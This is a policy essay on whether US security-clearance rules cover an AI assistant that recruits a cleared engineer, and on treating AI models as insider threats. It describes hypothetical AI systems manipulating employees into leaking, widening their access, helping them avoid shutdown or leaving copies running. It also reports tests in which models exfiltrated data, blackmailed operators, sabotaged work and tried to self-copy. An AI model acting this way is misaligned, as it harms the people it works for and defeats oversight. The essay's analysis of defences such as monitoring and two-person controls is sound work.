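It is unclear whether he would agree. Eight experts surveyed for the research organization FAR.AI disagreed about how well emotional bonding with an AI would work (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, 2026).

If Owen sends the report, the adjudicator has an easy case. The company's staff are "unauthorized persons" and may be able to read what he sends, though someone might argue that the assistant itself is not one. Other conditions in Guidelines K and M cover putting protected information on an unauthorized system, even if nobody receives it, and Owen would plainly have done that.

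Guideline K covers sensitive government information and companies' proprietary information as well as classified information. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the Department of Homeland Security reviewed an incident in which the acting cyber chief reportedly put government material into the public version of ChatGPT, which the department had not approved for its employees. The documents were unclassified, but ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) quotes a security executive who considers such "for official use only" material, especially contracting documents, sensitive by design. An adjudicator could therefore consider an upload like this one under the existing rules, whether or not the assistant had asked for anything.

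Guideline J, on criminal conduct, could also apply to Owen. One mitigating condition covers people who were "pressured or coerced" into the crime and are no longer under that pressure. This condition would not help him much, because the assistant persuaded him and he was free to close the app.

### A favor that involves no secrets

Suppose instead that Owen's managers plan to stop using the assistant for unclassified design work, and it asks him to speak up for it at the next project review. No rule requires him to report this. The duty to report elicitation does not apply, because the assistant is asking for his support, not protected information. The broader contractor rule on elicitation does not apply either, because the assistant is not trying to get any information from him.

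If he then speaks up for it, he has done nothing wrong, because engineers are supposed to give their opinions at project reviews. Guideline E might apply if he deceived his employer, since one condition covers lying to an employer or concealing relevant facts from one. If a manager asked whether anyone had encouraged him to take this position and he said no, that could count. Failing to mention the assistant probably wouldn't, because few people list everyone who has influenced them before they speak in a meeting.

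This is the emptiest row in the table, but the lack of coverage is not limited to AI. If a salesman for the company that makes the assistant had taken Owen to lunch and asked for the same favor, no clearance rule would clearly have required a report either, though Owen would at least have known that the salesman had something to gain.

The result is different if the assistant asks for something forbidden, such as unapproved access to a company computer system. Guideline M covers unauthorized use of a system and unauthorized changes to it, even if the system holds no protected information. Guideline E also covers breaking a written commitment made as a condition of employment, so Owen's signature on the company's computer policy might count against him. Unless the request was also a way to get at protected information, he would not have to report it beforehand and would break a rule only by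 agreeing to it.

### When the assistant asks for nothing

If Owen makes up his own mind, it is hard to argue that anyone recruited him. A book or documentary might have persuaded him just as well, and few people think clearance holders should have to report what they read. Unlike a book, an assistant can answer his objections and, in some products, remember what he said last week. That may make it more persuasive, but his change of mind still isn't a security violation.

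His colleagues would have to report him if he told them he was going to release the test report, though probably not if he only said the assistant had convinced him. The company has some legal protection if it passes on what it knows. The eCFR cites court decisions under which a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports the rules require.

Guideline I, on psychological conditions, would rarely help. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* summarizes a study by the research organization RAND on whether chatbots can cause or worsen delusions. RAND judged that the most likely near-term cases would be limited in scale and unlikely to affect people in key security roles. It was more concerned about someone deliberately using AI to manipulate particular people. Owen has no delusions in any version of the case, and his opinion of the program might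 be correct.

Once he releases the report, Guideline K applies exactly as it would if a foreign spy had asked for it.

Continuous vetting does not help in this version, because conversations set off none of its alerts. The same is true of every other version, except that a trip to Lisbon to see the supposed safety consultant could help slightly by setting one off. The engineer who sent his savings to K would be much easier to catch today, because his unpaid mortgage and bankruptcy could both set off alerts.

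### Do the existing rules already reach everything?

A government lawyer might say that the table understates adjudicators' power. Adjudicators may weigh all reliable information about Owen, and any remaining doubt counts against him. The lists of conditions under each guideline are also incomplete, since ODNI introduces every list with the word "include". Cervi quotes the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". He adds that judges may extrapolate from potential risks without waiting for an actual leak.

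The lawyer is mostly right about what adjudicators may do. If one of them learned that Owen spent every evening with an AI system that was urging him to release secrets, the lack of a rule about AI would not prevent a suspension while the government investigated. In a contested hearing, the rule on doubt would help the government only after it produced substantial evidence of a concern under a guideline. That requirement is not much of an obstacle, because the government can use the catch-all in Guideline E.

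An adjudicator has the discretion to act on almost anything, but she has to know about the conversations before she can have doubts about them. ODNI tells adjudicators to consider all "available" information, which for Owen could be a clean credit record and a questionnaire he filled in four years ago.

An adjudicator who used the rule on doubt against everyone convinced by an AI system's argument would be judging people by their sympathies, as investigators did in 1953.

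### Are the rules on conduct enough?

Another objection is that the government does not need to know who a recruiter is, because it can judge the insider by what he does. The decision about K supports this, and so do two cases from the Department of Energy, which runs its own clearance hearings.

In the Department of Energy's *PSH-24-0111* (2024), a man believed he was having an online romance with a famous actress. He sent the impostor more than $3,800 in cash and gift cards, using a nonprofit's bank account. A judge denied him access under the guidelines on personal conduct, finances and crime, without relying on Guideline B.

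The Department of Energy's *PSH-25-0205* (2025) concerned a man who admitted to an online relationship with someone he had never met or spoken to by telephone. He had made about $26,000 in transactions for this person and given them around $5,000 in gift cards. The department's security office raised the relationship and the payments under Guideline E.

These examples show that rules can work without a foreign tie, but the way the supposed actress came to light is less encouraging. According to ClearanceJobs, the romance led to a marital quarrel, and the police then arrested the man for assaulting one of his children. He had to report the arrest, and the department alleged that he was evasive about it because he feared the embezzlement would be discovered. At his hearing he still would not rule out that he had been talking to the actress.

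In all three cases the impostor wanted money, and the government could cite the payments as evidence. A recruiter who wants one document or one favor at work may leave no such evidence. Owen has no debts, has stolen nothing and is not in trouble with the police.

The conduct guidelines are enough to remove Owen after he releases the test report, and they may stop him from releasing a second one. They do much less to prevent the first release, even though a single leak of some secrets is enough to do the damage.

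### Could a foreign-built AI count as foreign?

The versions with an AI assistant use an American company's product. If the company were Chinese, more of the rules would apply, though fewer than one might expect.

Guideline L is the most useful rule before any leak. It covers paid or volunteer service for "any foreign national, organization, or other entity", whatever the subject. If Owen spent his weekends checking documents for a Chinese company's assistant, he would arguably be serving the company. Even if he wasn't, "entity" might cover the assistant itself, since the word is easier to apply to software than "person" is. If he sent the assistant the test report, the company would probably receive it, so Guidelines B and C would be worth charging alongside Guideline K.

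Owen would still not have to file a contact report, because chatting with a foreign company's software is not contact with a foreign national. It also wouldn't always be easy for an adjudicator to say what makes an AI system foreign. Owen might run a Chinese company's model on his own laptop, with nothing he types leaving his house, or he might use an American company's assistant that answers him from a data center in Ireland. If the concern is that a foreign government might read his messages, the Chinese model could well be safer.

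An AI system pursuing a goal that its developers never intended is a different concern that has little to do with nationality. If every foreign-built model counted as a foreign contact, people would file many reports about everyday uses such as homework and recipes, but the rule would miss the American assistant's request to Owen for the test report.

### Whose job is it to notice a recruitment?

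The most persuasive objection to the table is that adjudicators shouldn't be blamed for failing to notice a recruitment in progress. Their job is to decide whether a person is an acceptable risk, based on the facts they have. Noticing recruitment is the job of the people who receive reports, monitor networks and hunt spies.

The history of the reporting rules supports this division of labor. An older guide for contractors, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out rules on reporting contacts and then explains how foreign intelligence services recruit well-placed people. SEAD 3 follows the same principle by requiring agencies to analyze what clearance holders report, decide whether it could be a threat, and share anything important with counterintelligence and insider-threat staff. Agencies can do all of this without waiting for an adjudicator.

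The objection is slightly overstated, because adjudicators do try to predict recruitment. They ask about relatives in Moscow, unpaid debts and embarrassing secrets to find people whom a recruiter could reach through their families, bribe or blackmail. Those questions would not identify Owen, who is vulnerable only because he cares about safety and is willing to listen. There is probably no acceptable way to screen for those traits, and a missile program that did would lose some of its best engineers.

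So the complaint is better directed at the reporting rules, which don't require Owen to report anything while someone posing as an American is gaining his trust, or when an AI system asks for help that involves no protected information.

The policy behind those rules also draws Owen's attention to the wrong risks. The Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), or SEAD 3, gives clearance holders a continuing duty to be aware of the risks from foreign intelligence operations and possible terrorist activities. Owen could take that duty seriously for six months without ever considering Claire a risk.

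## Proposals to cover AI systems in personnel security

In every version of Owen's case, Owen was the insider and the AI system was at most his recruiter. Recent work on AI and insider threats mostly concerns a different problem, in which an organization gives an AI system access to its files and networks and the system misuses that access. Some of the remedies would also help in cases like Owen's.

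### AI models as insiders

In June 2026 Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, published *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo on AI models inside the US government. In it, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) define an insider by authorized access and by actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider means harm. They think AI models now meet both parts of the definition.

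On access, they point to how quickly the military and intelligence agencies have adopted AI:

- The Department of War runs AI models on its classified networks.
- GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users.
- AI agents that staff create on the platform may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.
- The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to scan for weaknesses that hackers could exploit.
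- AI systems reportedly help to identify and rank targets in live operations.

Proponents rely mainly on research tests as evidence that AI systems could cause harm. In these tests, models have secretly passed information to outsiders, blackmailed the people running them, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Proponents accept that misconduct in a test designed to provoke it does not show that a model will misbehave in normal use.

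They argue that insider-threat programs may miss these models because most definitions of an insider, "but not all", refer to "a person". Apollo Research's web version of the memo cites a section of the 2017 defense authorization act and a Defense Department instruction as examples, and adds that the contractor rules define an insider as "personnel". SEAD 3 and SEAD 4 may miss an AI recruiter for much the same reason.

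Pistillo and colleagues are right about the wording, but it may matter less than they suggest. Owen has a right to contest the loss of his clearance, so the government needs definitions and a procedure before it can take his access away. It can switch off a model without a hearing. The department already decides which networks and data a model may use, which is a kind of security approval. It matters more whether anyone then checks how an approved model uses its access.

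They also go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An agency can put a model through thousands of tests before giving it access to secrets, which no agency could do with Owen. But if one copy of a model has a hidden fault, every other copy probably has it too.

The memo recommends three measures:

- testing each model, in conditions like those of its actual job, to see whether it will misuse its access
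- monitoring it continuously, and reporting and blocking any attempt
- adding controls that would prevent harm even if the tests and the monitoring failed

Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to define the behavior that would disqualify a model from access, in effect writing adjudicative guidelines for software. Parts of SEAD 4 would transfer easily, such as Guideline K's conditions on viewing or copying information without authorization, but Guideline F, which covers financial considerations, would not because a model has no debts.

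None of these measures is meant to protect an employee whom an AI system is trying to win over. The memo lists "cleared personnel" among the things models can now reach, but its recommendations are all about the model. Its discussion of blackmail comes closest to the employee's problem, but it treats blackmail mainly as a possible leak. Under SEAD 3, a clearance holder would have to report being blackmailed by a model if it demanded protected information. A model that already had the files might demand something else, such as help in avoiding a shutdown.

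Monitoring the model could still help a lot. If Owen's assistant ran on his employer's network, a monitor could flag the message in which it asked him for unapproved access, even if Owen didn't report it. This may be the best chance of noticing a recruitment early. But the monitor would have to check for manipulation as well as hacking, and it would not cover conversations on Owen's own phone.

### British work on personnel security

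Two British researchers had instead approached the problem by starting with what security officers already do about people. Paul Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a short article published by RUSI in January 2025, they define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they would replace "person" with "entity" to cover AI.

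That change works well for their definition, but if ODNI made the same change to SEAD 3's definition of a foreign national, clearance holders might have to report contacts with every chatbot and arguably every American company.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) examine which of the usual security measures could apply to AI. The checks an employer makes before trusting someone are hard to apply, because a model has no criminal record, debts or suspicious travel. The nearest substitutes are testing its behavior and scrutinizing its training data. Measures used after someone has access apply much more easily, because an organization can limit what a model can reach, monitor it, investigate it and, if necessary, decommission it.

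Martin and Mercer briefly consider that an AI system might persuade a systems manager to expand its access by claiming that it could not do its work otherwise. This request is more realistic than most because it doesn't involve secrets or a cause, and the claim would often be true. Their list of measures for AI insiders also includes user training and reporting channels, though they don't specify what an employee should report. They call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI systems.

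A later study shows how easy it is to leave the employee out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It is written for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The safety case has to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, even if it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

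The researchers then compared their draft with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. To their surprise, they had not considered the "potential malign influence of AI over human employees". They had also overlooked that the agent might make a malicious employee more capable. They concluded that an AI system and a person could do harm together, with or without the person realizing it.

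RobotCorp is fictional and its safety case is unfinished, so this is not evidence of how often real companies make the same mistake. The draft recorded a related doubt that continued use of the agent might change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways. Barrett and colleagues rated it serious and thought that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it.

### Four possible rule changes

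Four changes to the rules for people could reduce the gap that Owen's case exposed. Two have published support in a related setting. The other two are logical options that none of these works proposes.

| Change | Published support | Case it would catch | Likely number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report any request to break a security rule | None in these works | An assistant asks Owen for unapproved access to a computer system | Modest if ODNI drafts it narrowly, enormous if not |
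| Report dependence on an AI system | None in these works | The engineer grows attached to her AI companion | Possibly tens of thousands |
| Cover AI recruiters in security briefings | Martin and Mercer, for users of an organization's own AI | Owen begins to wonder who "Claire" is | Some voluntary ones |
| Require two people for critical actions | Barrett and colleagues, for reviewing AI-written code | Owen agrees to make a forbidden change to a system | None |

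### Reporting any request to break a security rule

SEAD 3 already requires Owen to report attempts to get protected information from him. ODNI could extend this duty to any attempt to make him break a security rule, whoever or whatever is behind it. The change would be modest, since contractors once had to report efforts "to compromise a cleared employee".

The change would cover an assistant that asked Owen to give it unapproved access to a company computer system. Under the wider duty, he would break a rule just by not reporting the request, so an adjudicator who learned of it could act before any damage. The change would not cover an assistant that asked him to speak up for it at a project review, because speaking up breaks no rule. It would also not address the months of conversation before the request.

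The number of reports would depend on how the reporting requirement was drafted. AI agents constantly ask their users for permission to open files and run programs, and some of those requests will be against the rules. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users reported one such request a year, security offices would receive about 25,000 reports a week. People also make requests that are against the rules. Staff at Jack Teixeira's wing followed one another through secure doors, and under a broad requirement, everyone asked to hold a door open would have had to file a report.

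ODNI could avoid most of this by limiting the duty to requests for a serious violation, and agencies could use their own software to log routine requests. The duty would then depend more on Owen's judgment, which is a weakness if the assistant has spent six months influencing it.

The loss of privacy would be small, because Owen would report a request, not a whole relationship. The main risk to speech is that a nervous employee might report a colleague who had only urged him to take a safety concern to an inspector general. That route is lawful, and the rule should explicitly exempt such advice from reporting.

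Someone who had been tempted to agree might also be afraid to come forward. SEAD 4 gives people some credit for reporting promptly, but assuring them that they won't lose a clearance merely for having hesitated would probably do more to encourage reporting.

### Reporting dependence on an AI system

A duty to report dependence on an AI system would apply earliest of the four changes, before the system had requested anything. It is also the only one that would cover the engineer who talks to her companion app every night. It might well not cover Owen, who enjoys arguing about missile safety but could easily give up his assistant.

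ODNI would first have to define dependence. Hours of use would be a poor measure, as the conspiracy experiments suggest. Attachment would be more relevant, but people are bad at judging their own attachment, and the most attached people would have the strongest reason to deny it.

Even a fairly strict definition could produce a lot of reports. If, hypothetically, one in every 100 of the 5.4 million people eligible for classified access reported a dependence, there would be 54,000 reports, twice DCSA's backlog of alerts in June 2026. It is hard to see what a security officer would do with even a tenth as many, since he could not order the engineer to be less attached to an app and she would have done nothing wrong.

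The loss of privacy would be severe. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and fears, and an investigator assessing an employee's dependence on one would naturally ask to see the conversations. Reading them to find out what the employee has come to believe would also resemble the loyalty investigations of 1953.

The strongest reason not to make clearance holders report their conversations with chatbots may be the effect on people who need help. Since 1995, adjudicators have not been allowed to count mental health counseling by itself against anyone, partly so that people are not afraid to seek it. Some clearance holders probably talk to a chatbot about depression because they are not ready to see a therapist. If they had to report this, many would hide it or stop talking to anyone, and a person with a secret and nobody to confide in is an easier target for a recruiter.

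An agency worried about attachment to AI systems could instead offer confidential advice, separate from the security office. It would learn fewer names, but the people who came for advice would be more likely to tell the truth.

### Adding AI to security briefings

Agencies already have to train cleared employees every year to recognize insider threats, so they could cover AI recruiters in that training without changing any directive. A useful briefing would explain that an online friend may be software, that an AI system may ask for a favor instead of a document, and that employees must report requests for secrets even when they come from a chatbot.

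The briefing would be most likely to work in Claire's case. Owen has never met her, and he might see their six months of conversation about safety problems at work differently after a briefing that described almost exactly that. The warning might also make her arguments less persuasive. The briefing would create no new duty to report, but it would probably lead to a burst of voluntary reports in the following weeks, most of them about harmless people and products.

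Adding a few slides on AI to the end of an annual training day might achieve nothing. David Slater's training did not stop him, and most of the airmen inspectors consulted at Teixeira's wing thought their training was ineffective.

Training does not intrude on anyone's privacy, but a careless briefing could discourage legitimate speech. If it listed "expresses concern about safety" or "supports rights for AI systems" as warning signs, employees would keep those opinions to themselves and might report colleagues who did not. A better briefing would include the lawful channels through which Owen can raise his concerns. If the program's managers really are playing down its problems, he needs an alternative to leaking, and having one would take away a recruiter's best argument.

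### Requiring two people for critical actions

The other changes all depend on an employee noticing or admitting something. An employer can avoid this by requiring two people for certain actions, as the military does with nuclear weapons. If Owen needed a second engineer to approve any change to a sensitive system, the assistant would have to win over both of them. The requirement would apply regardless of who the recruiter was or whether Owen sincerely believed in its cause.

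Barrett and colleagues include such a rule in their safety case, with two useful refinements. The engineer who instructed the AI agent may not review its work, and reviewers do not see the agent's explanation of a change until they have looked at the code once. They propose a trial, not yet run, to find out whether reviewers catch more faults without the explanation.

They also acknowledge its limits. Two independent reviewers are harder to influence than one, but both could miss a fault the agent had hidden well. Even without a full explanation, the agent's description of its change could still direct the reviewers' attention to the wrong place.

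A second approver is useful only if that person is real and separate from the first. The employer would have to verify both identities, since an AI system could invent a colleague like the German engineer in the British test. The approvers are also not independent if both consult the same AI assistant before deciding.

The rule would generate no reports and would place almost no burden on privacy or speech. Nobody would have to worry about asking for help, because the rule would apply to everyone and imply no suspicion. It would require extra labor, so an employer could apply it only to a limited set of actions. It would also do little about leaks of documents that people use every day. Owen needs to read test reports to do his job, and no employer could have a colleague watch him read each one.

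Of the four changes, this is the most promising for dealing with favors that could damage a system. The duty to report requests is also worth having if ODNI drafts it narrowly, and better briefings would be cheap. A duty to report dependence would probably do more harm than good.

### Vetting at AI companies

Changes to SEAD 3 would bind only covered individuals, and most people who work at AI companies probably hold no clearance. Yet some of them work daily with the most capable AI systems, including ones the public has never used. They would be among the most useful people for an AI system to ask for help.

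Security advice for AI companies has concentrated on theft. RAND's 2024 study dealt with model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model. An attacker who stole them could misuse the model with almost no restrictions. RAND warned that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

A follow-up by RAND extends the same framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model better or cheaper to train. These are harder to protect because they exist in conversations and in people's heads as well as in code. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and require two people to copy them, but it cannot apply these controls to what a researcher remembers. Protecting insights therefore depends more on whom the company employs and what those people come to believe.

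The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies in its *Foundational Security Practices* to set up programs to detect insider threats. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help the agencies could give, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials had also floated a ban on foreign employees working with the most advanced models, but dropped it from an executive order that month after the industry objected.

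That ban would have been a much cruder version of Guideline B. It would have excluded a loyal Canadian but not an American whom a model had persuaded to leave a copy of it running.

The companies have become more worried about insiders since then. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some former employees were not surprised, because staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Researchers interviewed for DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

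Figures from the research firm Revelio Labs, which Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports, show a rise in hiring for jobs that deal with insider threats:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |

One of the OpenAI jobs, a senior investigator role, requires a US security clearance and pays a base salary of up to $500,000. The person investigating the staff may therefore have passed a government background check that most of the staff have not passed.

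The people AI labs have recruited from US intelligence are mostly preparing for human opponents. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes the hiring as a response to foreign spies. Security officers cited by Huxiu recommend lie detector tests and checks on employees' backgrounds, social connections and finances. Clearance investigators look at roughly the same things, and Owen would pass nearly all of the checks.

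Vetting by a company could also be harder on its critics than vetting by the government. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Huxiu connects the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. There is no suggestion that an AI system influenced the three, but a company that looked for employees with strong opinions about the dangers of AI would single out much of its safety team. A contractor's employee who loses a clearance over something like this can usually ask for a hearing before a DOHA judge, while an employee of an AI company has only whatever protection her contract and employment law provide.

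The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, does not seem to address personnel security. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection, which do not include staff vetting: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and oversight by a committee of the board. The controls are supposed to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A model that persuaded an employee to open the system for it might not count as hacking.

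The companies have until January 31, 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for these controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitments are voluntary and concern technical safety controls, so a company could meet them without vetting anyone. It could also go further and have its monitors look for attempts to manipulate staff, or require two people for any transfer of a model's weights. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. His office is also responsible for SEAD 3 and SEAD 4, so he would be well placed to suggest such measures.
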